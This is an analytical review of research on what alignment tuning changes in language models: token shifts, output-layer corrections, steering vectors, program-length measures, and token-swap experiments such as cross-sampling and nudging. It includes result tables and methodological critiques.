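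Like other word lists, the rules mislabel some words. They count "robust" and "navigate" as discourse markers, though a tagger would label them an adjective and a verb. They also count "could" as a hedge, even in "she could swim at four", where it describes an ability.

Four pairs consist of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The table gives the average amplification ratio across features.

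| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

The high p-values do not justify Mahapatra's conclusion that alignment training does not make the stylistic divergence worse. They mean only that the test did not detect a difference, and the ratios behind these averages are so uneven that the test could miss even a large change. Tuned OLMo's ratio averages 104.60 over 24 features, and headers alone, with a ratio of about 2,097, contribute 87 of those points.

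That ratio also depends heavily on the baseline. Headers made up only 0.000042% of Dolma, the text collection used as the baseline for OLMo, but 0.034% of the Pile, the baseline for most of the other models. Measured against the Pile, the same OLMo responses would have a header ratio of about 2.6 and would no longer look extreme.

Feature counts and token shifts can disagree even when both are accurate. Suppose a tuned model writes an answer with eight headers. Given that answer as a forced prefix, the base model might fail to predict the first header but predict the other seven, because the pattern is now in the text. A token analysis would record one shift, while a feature count would record eight headers, compared with possibly none in an answer the base model wrote alone. In another answer, tuning might replace "But" with "However" in five places and do the reverse in five others. The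 token analysis would record ten shifts, but the feature counts would stay the same.

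## Shifts that a change to the output layer can reproduce

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* classifies a shift by whether a limited change to the base model can reproduce it, rather than by its token, as word lists and part-of-speech tags do. Chen and colleagues froze the base model, trained only a correction to its output layer to imitate the tuned model, and defined whatever the correction recovered as superficial. This criterion can class a shift at "However" as deep and one at a number as superficial.

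### The correction

A language model's layers turn the preceding text into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. The output layer multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row per token, and each row produces that token's score. In Llama-2-7B, h has 4,096 numbers and W has 32,000 rows. Chen and colleagues added a trainable matrix D of the same size:

corrected scores = (W + D) × h

They gave the tuned and corrected models the same text and adjusted D to minimise the KL divergence between their predictions, summed over all positions t:

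loss = Σ KL(Tₜ‖Cₜ)

Here Tₜ is the tuned model's distribution and Cₜ is the corrected model's. The corrected model is trained to match the tuned model's probabilities because training on outside data could have added knowledge that the tuned model lacks.

The correction can depend on context. Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, and the first was 1 at the start of an answer and 0 elsewhere. If the row of D for "To" were (4, 0), "To" would gain 4 points at the start and nothing later. The offsets that Cohen and colleagues learned can't do this, because they are the same at every position.

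But the correction can use only what the base model's layers have already computed. Suppose the hidden state records whether each of two numbers is odd, and the model must predict whether their sum is odd. The sum is odd when exactly one of the numbers is, and a weighted sum of the two facts can't detect this. If either odd number alone is enough to make the model predict "odd", two odd numbers push it further toward "odd", although their sum is even. An earlier layer would have to combine the two facts first.

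### What the correction recovered

The table shows the results for Llama-2. The AdvBench column gives the share of responses to harmful requests that received the highest harmfulness score from a GPT judge. The TruthfulQA column gives the share of answers that were both true and informative.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | ToxiGen toxicity score | AdvBench harmful | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
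| 7B base | 3.7% | 0.77 | 66% | 34% |
| 7B base with Lin and colleagues' prompt | 4.9% | 0.00 | 7% | 41% |
| 7B tuned on the LIMA examples | 5.8% | 0.86 | 84% | 42% |
| 7B corrected | 14.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 66% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 0.85 | 80% | 23% |
| 13B base with Lin and colleagues' prompt | 17.7% | 0.00 | 5% | 50% |
| 13B tuned on the LIMA examples | 11.4% | 0.91 | 82% | 51% |
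| 13B corrected | 22.6% | 0.00 | 0% | 55% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 0.00 | 0% | 71% |

Across the 7B and 13B models combined, the correction recovered 58% of the chat models' gain on GSM8K and 78% of their gain on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA share was 94% at 7B but 67% at 13B. The TruthfulQA test had 100 questions, so the remaining gap at 7B is two answers.

The mathematics result is weaker for other model families. The correction recovered 25% of the gain for Mistral-7B (22.4% for the base model, 27.7% corrected and 44.0% tuned) and 38% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model (63.8%, 67.0% and 72.3%). Only the Llama-2 results support the claim that most of the improvement in mathematics is superficial.

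The comparison with the prompt and the LIMA examples also favours the correction, because it learned from 3,138 questions from the same four datasets as the test questions, while the other two methods used general examples. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on AdvBench, so the 0% doesn't show that the correction learned when to refuse.

A shift can be superficial in this sense and still be important. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on data that broke its safety training, after which 96% of its responses to AdvBench were harmful. Adding a similar correction reduced this to 8%, while the model's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell only from 46.6% to 45.6%.

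That second correction uses the base model's highest token scores as its input instead of the hidden state. Models of different sizes in a family usually share a vocabulary, so a correction trained on a 7B model can also guide a 13B one. It raised Llama-2-13B's GSM8K accuracy from 6.6% to 16.8%. Proxy-tuning with the 7B chat model reached 26.4% on the same test, so the correction, a fixed linear rule, reproduced about half of proxy-tuning's gain without running any small models during decoding.

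Chen and colleagues also measured KL divergence by position over 100 test samples. The correction brought the high early values close to zero but left a clear gap later in the response, which they attribute to deeper knowledge. Repetition may explain part of this pattern. Thousands of training responses begin in a few similar ways, so the correction is trained many times on openings such as "To find", whereas later tokens depend more on the particular question. A shift that the correction fails to reproduce may require a change to earlier layers, or only more training examples.

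### Fifteen changes in one answer

In one of the paper's word problems, Toula buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 per dozen, 2 dozen mini cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen mini cheesecakes at $55. The right total is 204 + 160 + 330 = $694. The base model adds the three prices per dozen and answers $203. The tuned model writes a numbered list with one multiplication per line and answers $694. The corrected model also gets the three products right, but adds them up to $894.

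Chen and colleagues list 15 tokens in the tuned answer that differ from the base model's first choice. They don't give the tokens' positions, so those in the table are inferred from the text. The word-list column uses the lists of Zhao and colleagues, with numerals and the multiplication sign classed as mathematics. The last column is a judgment about whether each change affects the final total.

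| Base → tuned | Likely place | Word list | Part of speech | Affects the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "##" → "To" | Opening word | Other | Function | Possibly |
| "solve" → "find" | "To find" | Other | Content | Unlikely |
| "," → "of" | "cost of the pastries" | Other | Function | Unlikely |
| "find" → "calculate" | "need to calculate" | Other | Content | Unlikely |
| "total" → "cost" | "the cost of each type" | Other | Content | Possibly |
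| "The" → "1" | Start of the numbered list | Mathematics | Number | Possibly |
| "The" → "Don" | "Donuts" | Other | Content | Unlikely |
| "cost" → "x" | "3 dozen donuts x $68" | Mathematics | Symbol | Possibly |
| blank → "2" | Unclear | Mathematics | Number | Possibly |
| "6" → "2" | Unclear | Mathematics | Number | Possibly |
| "8" → "6" | First digit of "694" | Mathematics | Number | Yes |
| "##" → "There" | "Therefore" | Other | Content | Unlikely |
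| "is" → "that" | "that Toula bought" | Other | Function | Unlikely |
| "was" → "at" | "at the bakery" | Other | Function | Unlikely |
| "was" → "is" | "is $694" | Other | Function | Unlikely |

The change from "The" to "1" starts a numbered list, which is a layout change. However, the word list labels it mathematics, and a part-of-speech analysis that treats numbers as content labels it substantive. The change from "8" to "6" gets the same two labels, although it corrects the sum. The two changes to "2" are ambiguous without their positions, because "2" appears in the tuned answer as a list number, in "2 dozen" and in "$204".

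The share of stylistic changes depends almost entirely on the rule:

| What counts as stylistic | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on the style list | 0 | 0% |
| The same, after joining fragments into words | 1 | 7% |
| Function words | 5 | 33% |
| Function words, numbers and symbols | 10 | 67% |
| Changes unlikely to affect the total | 8 | 53% |
| All changes except "8" → "6" | 14 | 93% |

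The style list matches nothing because it contains "therefore" but not "There" or "to". Yet Chen and colleagues single out the opening "To find" as a major change of style. Counting numbers and symbols as function words, as O'Connor and Andreas do, raises the share from 33% to 67%.

The paper's criterion is hard to apply to these 15 changes because the corrected model's answer differs from the tuned model's after "To find the total cost of the". The correction reproduced the first three changes, which fall within that shared text, but not the correct first digit of the sum. The other 11 are still unclassified. To classify them, researchers could run the corrected model on the tuned model's answer and check its first choice at each of the 15 positions.

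The correction also produced shifts that tuning did not. After "To find the total cost of the", both the base and tuned models predicted "past", the start of "pastries", but the corrected model wrote "items".

### Structure that changes the calculation

Chen and colleagues describe superficial knowledge as restyling tokens without changing the model's understanding of the text, and they include step-by-step structure in it. In the pastry problem, however, the calculation changed along with the structure. The base model had added the prices without multiplying them by the quantities.

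The other two examples show that structure alone sometimes corrects the base model's answer. In one, an alarm rings four times, then three times as long, then half as long as that. The base model adds 4, 3 and 2 and keeps adding, while the corrected model works through the steps and reaches 4 + 12 + 6 = 22, as the tuned model does. In the other, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The corrected model sets out its steps clearly but overlooks that he runs them three times a week, and gives the base model's wrong answer of 180 metres instead of 540.

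The best defence of the term is that the base model could already multiply 3 by 68 and only needed prompting. But a change that adds no new ability can still turn a wrong answer into a right one, as with the opening "Okay" in the study by Wang and colleagues.

An even simpler change is to add a single list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's hidden state at every position. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained such a vector with reinforcement learning while keeping all the model's weights fixed. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 14.3% to 29.4%, about half the gain from full reinforcement learning, which reached 43.8%.

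The vector worked mainly by making "To" more likely as the first token, the same opening as in the pastry answer. When Sinii and colleagues added "To" after each question without using the vector, the base model gained 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the favoured opening was "Step".

Part of the gap that these methods close comes from random sampling, since the Qwen base model scored 24.8% with greedy decoding and no vector. The gain from "To" still appeared with both random sampling and greedy decoding.

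When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector of the same size at a slightly earlier point in the last layer, so that one more processing step followed it, accuracy rose to 38.8%. This closed 83% of the gap instead of 51%. If researchers defined superficial changes as those made at or after this earlier point, far more of the improvement would count as superficial.

### Facts in a linear layer

The output-layer criterion can also misclassify knowledge. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", the base model gives "Sydney" a score of 6 and "Canberra" a score of 5. Training could align the row of D for "Canberra" with the hidden state at this position, so that it adds 2 points there and nothing where the hidden state is unrelated. "Canberra" would then score 7, above "Sydney" at 6. The criterion defines this change as superficial even though it supplies a fact.

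Distillation keeps facts that the tuned model lacks out of the correction, but if tuning taught the model a new fact, the correction can still learn it from the tuned model's probabilities.

Linear layers can store many such associations, as Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, show for an idealised case. Each of p random inputs, such as cities, has its own correct output, such as a country, and a matrix with d rows and d columns must give that output the highest score. For large d, the maximum number of associations satisfies:

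p × ln p = d² / 2

With d = 4,096, this gives about 630,000 associations. Hidden states in a real model are not random, so the figure isn't an estimate for Llama-2, but it shows that a linear layer can store much more than a preference for certain openings.

Linear maps can also read out facts a model already holds. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) tested whether one linear map per relation, plus a constant, could produce the model's own answer from a subject's hidden state. For almost half of the relations, the map did so more than 60% of the time. It did poorly on others, such as the name of a company's chief executive, even though the model predicted those answers accurately. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found linearly readable answers in all five language models it examined, for subjects not used to train the maps.

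*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) reports earlier findings that how well this works varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the relation, as well as the kind of fact. Two facts that tuning made equally prominent could therefore be classified differently because the base model happens to encode one in a form that is easier to decode.

### Superficiality as program length

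Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can extract. Their own measure, program length, allows any method of adapting the model. For a target score δ and a pretrained model θ, the formal definition is:

C(task at δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ with access to θ

A model is adaptable to the task with a budget of b bits if C is at most b. The researchers plot the best score they can find for each program length, without choosing a budget below which a change counts as superficial. The plotted lengths are only upper bounds on C because no procedure can always find the shortest program.

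The length includes the Python script and any examples or weights it stores, but not standard software libraries. The program uses the model's predictions to compress the text it stores. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about 10 bits. Text that the model finds predictable therefore adds little to the length.

By this measure, changing the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model. For Llama-2-7B, the matrix D has about 131 million entries, which take up 2.1 billion bits (262 megabytes) at 16 bits each. Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the output-layer method to a newer model, Olmo3-7B, and found that other programs were shorter and more accurate on GSM8K.

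The two definitions also lead to different conclusions about mathematics. Chen and colleagues found that the output layer recovered only part of the gain, and concluded that tuning for reasoning changes more than the output layer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat their half-kilobyte program for Olmo3-32B as evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The choice of models may explain some of this disagreement. Llama-2-7B solves 3.7% of GSM8K problems before tuning, and a newer base model may have learned much more mathematics in pretraining.

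High scores can still require much longer programs. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, the model improved little with programs longer than about 10,000 bits. Those stages included GSM8K training questions, which may explain part of the difference.

A short program isn't necessarily stylistic either. A 625-kilobyte file has room for thousands of new facts. And correcting a single answer may take far fewer bits than adding the general ability to get such answers right. If the base model gave "6" a probability of 0.2 at the start of the pastry total, storing the right digit would take only 2.3 bits. But that would solve only one problem, and the definition requires a good score over the whole task, so the program would have to improve the model's addition in general.

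### Information the base model can supply

A third approach is to ask whether the base model can produce the same content when given a suitable prompt. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) conclude in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that it can, and that tuning captures the useful part of the base model's behaviour without extending it.

They first looked for useful information that tuning had suppressed. For each response from Llama-2-7b-chat, they drew five from the base model and had GPT-4 judge whether the chat response covered their content. Base responses with much content missing from the chat response tended to be unhelpful, and a single chat response often combined points that the base model had spread over several responses. If five base responses each give one tip for managing time and the chat response lists all five, the chat model's token choices may shift towards content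 words at each new tip, even though the base model had offered every tip.

Lake and colleagues then tried to make the base model imitate the chat model. To measure how similar two responses were, they removed common words and word endings, then divided the number of distinct words the responses shared by the number of distinct words in the two combined. On 434 questions about controversial topics, they compared each chat response with the most similar of five base responses.

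| Prompt for the base model | Similarity to the chat response | Factual accuracy, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Three fixed examples answered by the chat model | 0.26 | 4.01 |
| The same, with summaries of the chat model's answers | 0.31 | 4.09 |

Two chat responses to the same question had an average similarity of 0.36, and GPT-4 rated the chat model's factual accuracy at 4.26. On a second set, of 50 open-ended questions, the prompt with summaries reached a similarity of 0.33, almost the same as the chat model's 0.34.

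The summaries weaken this as evidence about knowledge, because the last prompt summarizes the chat model's answer to the same question the base model must answer, so it can supply facts as well as style. The comparison also sets the best of five base responses against an average pair of chat responses. This can show whether the base model ever comes close, but the average base response with the summary prompt had a similarity of only 0.25 on the controversial questions.

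Shared words are also a crude measure of content. The software that Lake and colleagues used has a standard list of common words it can remove, and the list includes "not". Without that word, "This mushroom is edible" and "This mushroom is not edible" have a similarity of 1.

The accuracy ratings are better evidence for their conclusion, because most of the improvement came before the base model saw any summary. On the open-ended questions, three fixed examples raised the base model's rating from 3.43 to 4.71, slightly above the chat model's 4.62. The base model still rated lower for depth, at 4.04 against 4.72, and its responses were shorter. On questions like these, the chat model's advantage seems to come more from how much it says than from facts the base model lacks. Neither set tests arithmetic, so the results don't extend to changes such as the one from "8" to "6".

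## Swapping tokens to test whether a shift matters

Researchers can test whether a shifted token matters by replacing it and letting a model continue the text. If the final answer changes from wrong to right, the replacement had a downstream effect, regardless of its word class or KL divergence. The result depends on where the new token comes from, which model continues the text, and what counts as a different outcome.

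### Comparing two continuations

R2R ("Roads to Rome"), a system from 2025, lets a small model write most of a response and calls on a large model only where the small one would take a different line of reasoning. To train it, the developers had to separate differences in reasoning from differences in wording. They used R1-1.5B and R1-32B, two reasoning models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Both are tuned, so the results don't describe the effect of tuning, but the same procedure would work for a base model and a tuned one:

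1. The large model writes a response, and both models choose a next token at every position in it.
2. If they choose the same token, the position counts as identical.
3. If they differ, the researchers make two copies of the text so far and add one model's token to each.
4. The large model continues both copies to the end of the sentence.
5. A judge, the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares the two versions. If the difference affects the meaning, reasoning, logic or conclusions, the position is divergent. Otherwise it is neutral.

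The judge's instructions include an example pair for each label. In the divergent pair, one sentence proposes integration by parts and the other proposes substitution. In the neutral pair, one sentence gives a ratio as "now 11/25" and the other says it changed from 5/12 to 11/25 after 50 people joined. The neutral example is debatable because the instructions also tell the judge to treat new information as divergent. The neutral label fits that rule only if the earlier text had already mentioned the old ratio and the 50 people.

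The table shows the shares for 16.1 million tokens of sampled text.

| Type of problem | Positions where the tokens differ | Divergent positions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11.8% | 6.0% |
| Code | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Question answering | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| All | 15.5% | 8.0% |

About half of the differences were neutral. With greedy decoding, which avoids chance differences between draws, the overall share of divergent positions was about three percentage points lower.

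To check the judge, four undergraduates independently labelled 1,357 differences from six competition problems. A majority of three annotators labelled 24.8% of them divergent, but all three chose that label for only 11.9%. The judge labelled 35% divergent. It identified 88% of the cases the majority considered divergent, but 38% of the cases it flagged were ones the majority considered neutral. The fourth annotator did slightly worse on both measures.

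The judge agreed with the majority on 84% of the differences, and the fourth annotator agreed with the majority on 82%. Corrected for chance, these rates are kappas of about 0.62 and 0.58. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another person. But the annotators' disagreement with each other suggests that many differences have no clear label, even when people can read the sentences that follow.

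### How far to continue, and with which model

A one-sentence continuation mostly tests local meaning. It can flag a harmless change, such as two steps in a different order, and miss a small change that causes trouble later. Extending the continuations from one sentence to five on a set of competition problems lowered the divergent share only from 2.91% to 2.66%. This is a net change, so larger changes in both directions could have partly cancelled out, and five sentences may still end long before the final answer.

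Suppose each continuation runs to the end of the response, and the system keeps the small model's token only if the large model can still finish from there with a response of equal quality. Then each step preserves the quality of the best available ending, so the finished response is provably as good as one the large model would have written alone.

The proof assumes that the judge never overlooks a loss, however small. If each of 50 "neutral" swaps reduced the chance of a correct answer by 1% of its current value, the chance would fall to about 61% of its starting value (0.99⁵⁰). A judge comparing two versions at a time could easily miss each of those losses.

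The one-sentence labels can be checked against accuracy. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the small model solved 2 problems and the large one 17. When the large model replaced the small model's token only at divergent positions, the combination solved 16. With weaker judges of 7 and 3 billion parameters, it solved 12 and 11. Most of the differences that the best judge labeled neutral therefore seem to have been harmless, although one run on 30 problems can't detect a small loss.

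The finished system uses a small network to predict the labels, because producing two continuations at every difference would be too slow. On 60 AIME problems, the system solved 55% while using the large model for 12.4% of tokens. A version trained to flag every difference, neutral or not, used the large model slightly more often but solved only 40%, because using replacements on neutral differences left too few for the others.

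The result also depends on which model writes the continuations in step 4. The large model writes both, so at the start they differ only in the swapped token. But a strong model can recover from a poor token that would mislead a weak one. A study of tuning should run the comparison twice, once with the base model continuing both copies and once with the tuned model. If "Let's" corrects an answer only when the base model continues, the tuned model could have reached the answer without that word.

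### Cross-sampling between a base and a tuned model

*Sparse but Critical* measures accuracy directly instead of using a judge. In its method, cross-sampling, one model writes the response, but a second model supplies the next token wherever the JS divergence between the two models' next-token distributions exceeds a cut-off ε.

In the forward direction, the base model writes and the RLVR-trained version supplies replacement tokens. The reverse direction swaps the roles. The researchers limit the number of replacements to k, after which the model that is writing finishes alone. They vary k to see how accuracy changes with the number of replacements.

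The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. The counts exclude cases where the second model supplied the token that the first had drawn anyway.

| Test and training method | Direction | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Forward | 38 (3.86%) | 8.23% | Above 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 (5%) | 25.52% | Below 8.3% |
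| AIME 2024, DAPO | Forward | 280 (7.8%) | 8.23% | Above 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Reverse | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Forward | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3% | Above 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 (4.73%) | 12.71% | Below 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Forward | 230 (6.47%) | 5% | Above 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Reverse | 181 (9.89%) | 32% | Below 4.5% |

For SimpleRL on AIME 2024, the cut-offs were 0.03 in the forward direction and 0.05 in reverse. The forward test intervened 75 times per response and changed the token 38 times. The reverse test intervened 51 times per response and changed the token 29 times. Some of these changes come only from random sampling.

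These results show that a small share of positions can account for most of a large gain in accuracy, and that the base model can complete a correct solution if another model chooses a few dozen of the tokens. Neither conclusion follows from divergence measurements alone, since a position can have high divergence without affecting the answer.

A sufficiently low cut-off would make recovery unavoidable. *Sparse but Critical* proves a bound for a version of the rule that uses KL:

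KL(mixed responses‖second model's responses) ≤ ε × N

Here N is the expected number of positions without an intervention. With ε = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the two distributions over whole responses could differ by at most 1 nat, so their accuracies would probably be similar. The paper also proves a bound of this form for a weighted version of JS. With ε = 0.03 and N of about 900, that bound would be 27, far above the maximum JS of 0.693. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee the published recovery, so the recovery is a more informative result.

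On AIME 2025, the mixture scored just over 14%, slightly higher than the 12.71% of the SimpleRL model alone. The researchers suggest that the mixture may avoid some of the trained model's failures, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. Each score comes from 32 responses to each of 30 problems, which leaves a sampling error of up to about one percentage point, and the mixture was tested at many values of k, any of which could have scored well by chance.

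Accuracy changed gradually with k in both directions, and even the first few interventions had a measurable effect. But interventions were always made in order from the start of the response. Making the same number at later positions would show how much of that effect comes from intervening early.

### Swaps that look interchangeable

Many of the swapped tokens in *Sparse but Critical* looked plausible and even interchangeable to a reader. The researchers conclude that models can be sensitive to wording that makes no difference to people. They may be right, and the earlier experiments with "Okay" and "To" support this, but cross-sampling doesn't isolate the effect because the 38 changes occur together. If 35 were synonyms that had no effect and the other three led the model to the right method, accuracy would still rise and most of the swaps would still look interchangeable.

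In R2R, replacing only the divergent tokens recovered nearly all of the large model's score. This seems to conflict with this conclusion, but the judge in R2R read whole sentences, while a list of swapped pairs shows only the tokens. In a hypothetical case, "We" and "The" might look equivalent as sentence openings, but a judge who saw them lead to "We can use symmetry" and "The brute-force method is" would call the pair divergent.

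A direct test would have readers label each swap in context without seeing the final answers, then run cross-sampling with only the swaps they called interchangeable. If accuracy still rose from 8% towards 25%, differences that readers consider unimportant would be affecting the model's answers. If it stayed near 8%, the gain would come from the other swaps.

### Nudging a base model when it is uncertain

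Cross-sampling and the labelling procedure for R2R both run the second model at every position. *Nudging* instead uses the base model's uncertainty to decide where to intervene:

1. A large base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a cut-off.
2. A small tuned model supplies the next word, including any attached punctuation, as in "Sure,".
3. The base model resumes from the new text.

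The small model also helps determine when the response ends. Each time it intervenes, it generates a short continuation, and if that continuation ends the response, the system keeps the whole continuation.

The rule works because base models are often uncertain at shifted positions. A cut-off of 0.5 selected only 11% of all positions but captured over 80% of those where the tuned model's token had a base rank above 3. Most of the selected positions may still be unshifted. If 60 of 1,000 positions were shifted and the rule selected 48 of them, the other 62 of its 110 selections would be unshifted. At those 62, the two models might agree, or the tuned model's token might be the base model's second or third choice.

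The largest gain over the better of the two models alone came on last-letter concatenation, which asks for the last letters of several words joined together. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results, 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for the others. The accuracies below are percentages.

| Large base model and small tuned model | Base alone | Small tuned alone | Combined | Large tuned alone |
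|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 70B and 7B | 1.3 | 7.3 | 38.7 | 31.3 |
| Gemma-2, 27B and 2B | 6.7 | 4.7 | 86.0 | 82.0 |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Gemma result is strong evidence that a small model can bring out an ability it mostly lacks itself. The small tuned model solved only 4.7% of the problems, so it is unlikely to have supplied the answers to 86%. With OLMo, no choice of words from the small model helped, perhaps because the base model couldn't do the task. The base model's own tuned version also scored zero.

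The 27B Gemma model's rise from 6.7% to 86% reflects both better reasoning and more success at following the instruction and stopping in time. Without nudging, it also scored only 17.7% on MMLU, where random guesses among the four choices would average 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

Most of the inserted words were layout markers, such as "Great" and "1.", or discourse cues, such as "In" and "Here". In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team and 26 are called back. Llama-2-70B alone answers that 21 students were not called back. With the nudges "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", it works through the problem and reaches 17. A word list would classify these nudges as stylistic, which fits their local meaning, but they came before a different calculation.

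On three tests with Gemma-2, using a larger base model raised accuracy substantially, while replacing the smallest tuned model with a larger one helped little. This suggests that the ability came mainly from the base model. Results were fairly stable for cut-offs between 0.2 and 0.5. The method also outscored proxy-tuning, which adjusts the probabilities at every position, on average in all three model families (58.0% to 53.2% with Llama-2, for example), so gains of this size don't require adjusting every position.

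### Forcing and suppressing particular words

A simpler intervention is to start a base model's response to every question with the same word, one typical of a tuned model, such as "Sure". In *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, Yang and Holtzman (2025) found that starting responses this way reduced the base model's branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. The branching factor equals e raised to the average entropy, so a model that always chose evenly between two tokens would have a branching factor of 2. Alignment tuning also reduced it, by nearly an order of magnitude, in one case from 12 to 1.2.

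Yang and Holtzman take this as support for the view that tuning steers a model towards predictable paths that the base model already contains. The experiment shows that a short opening can make later text more predictable, but not that the text is better, because a model stuck repeating one sentence also has a branching factor close to 1. To support a claim about ability, the experiment would also have to measure correctness.

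The opposite intervention sets a word's probability to zero throughout a response. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) suppresses words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" in reasoning models. Across five model series, this shortened the reasoning by 27–51% without a substantial loss of performance. But in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) find that suppressing words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore" harms reasoning, while suppressing other tokens has little effect.

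The two studies suppress different words and test different models, so their results needn't conflict. "Therefore" introduces a conclusion, whereas "Hmm" may only delay one. Neither intervention prevents the model from doing what the suppressed word usually introduces. Suppose a model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6, "But" 0.3 and "So" 0.1, and that both "Wait" and "But" would begin a check of the previous step. With "Wait" suppressed, "But" rises to 0.75 and "So" to 0.25. The model still checks its work 75% of the time, compared with 90% before.

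If suppressing a word such as "Wait" does little harm, the model can do without the word, but checking may still be useful. Serious harm is also ambiguous, because a ban may force the model into awkward text where the word is the only natural choice. Replacing single occurrences of "Wait" with "But" would better separate the word's effect from that of its function.

### Selecting an ability or supplying an answer

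A large downstream effect doesn't establish that the swapped token carried knowledge. Suppose someone asks which planet has the shortest day, and a base model answers "Earth". Two different swaps could correct this answer. A tuned model could replace "Earth" with "Jupiter", which supplies the answer. Or it could insert "Let's" earlier, after which the base model compares the planets and writes "Jupiter" itself. The second swap leads the base model to use an ability it already had.

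Even the first swap doesn't prove that tuning taught the fact, because "Jupiter" may have been the base model's second choice. Repeated sampling can test this. If the base model answers correctly with probability q on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.02 and n = 100, the chance of at least one correct answer is 87%. A correct answer among many samples is good evidence of existing ability if guessing is unlikely to produce it, so it is weak evidence on a multiple-choice question.

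The small number of swaps in cross-sampling also doesn't prove that they only select an ability. A choice between two equally plausible tokens can convey up to one bit, and an AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, takes about 10 bits to specify. So 38 choices made by a model that can read the question and the partial solution could in principle convey far more than the answer. There is no sign that the swaps work as a code, but they can include a formula, a key number or the first digit of the result, any of which would supply part of the solution.

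Fixed openings such as "Okay" avoid this leak because they contain no information about a particular problem. The experiments by Wang, Dravid and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence of existing ability than forward cross-sampling is, even though cross-sampling recovered a larger proportion of some gains. The evidence from *Nudging* falls between the two in strength, because the small model's words depend on the question, but the small model often can't solve the problem itself.

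If a reverse swap of 29 tokens destroys the gain, the tuned model's solutions depended on something at those positions, but the tokens there did not necessarily contain the model's knowledge. A wrong step early in a proof can prevent a competent mathematician from finishing it. Similarly, replacing tokens may damage a response without removing any ability from the model.

### Controls for swap tests

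Random swaps at matched positions can show whether the chosen locations matter. *Sparse but Critical* includes this baseline for DAPO on AIME 2024, and accuracy rose much more slowly with random replacements than with targeted ones. But the comparison counts all replacements, including those that leave the token unchanged. Of the 410 targeted replacements needed to reach the trained model's accuracy, 280 changed the token. At random positions, where the models usually agree, perhaps only 40 of 410 would change it. The slower improvement could therefore result partly from changing fewer tokens.

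A fairer baseline would match the number of tokens that change, their distance from the start, their place in the sentence and the base model's entropy. R2R used its large model more often near the beginning and end of each line of thought, so a random position in the middle of a sentence is a poor comparison.

Reverse tests need another baseline, because almost any interference can damage a long solution. At each selected position, researchers could replace the tuned model's token with a different token that is also plausible under the tuned model, ideally one about as probable as the base model's choice. If these replacements lower accuracy from 25% to 20% and the base model's tokens lower it to 8%, most of the damage comes from the base model's particular choices. If both lower it to 8%, the solutions were fragile at those positions.

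Paraphrase swaps test whether an effect comes from the exact wording or from its meaning. Researchers could replace an inserted "Let's work through this" with "We can take this in steps", and separately with an irrelevant phrase of the same length. Suppose accuracy is 10% with no insertion, 40% with the original, 38% with the paraphrase and 12% with the irrelevant phrase. The instruction to work in steps would then explain most of the gain. If accuracy with the paraphrase were also 12%, the exact wording would matter, perhaps because of the contexts in which it appeared during training.

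Every comparison also needs several continuations from each version, since a single sampled answer can change without any swap. Suppose the answer is correct in 50 of 100 continuations of the original text and 60 of 100 continuations of the swapped text. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the 10-point gain is weak evidence. With 400 continuations of each, the standard error falls to 3.5 points. A researcher who tests hundreds of positions must confirm the largest effects on fresh samples, because some will look large by chance.

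The same applies to a judge's labels. R2R describes a suitable baseline for sampled text, which is how often the judge finds a divergence between two continuations by the large model alone. If a judge called 40% of pairs divergent after a swap and 35% divergent without one, only 5 of the 40 percentage points could be attributed to the swap. R2R's own sampled data used one pair per difference to save computation.
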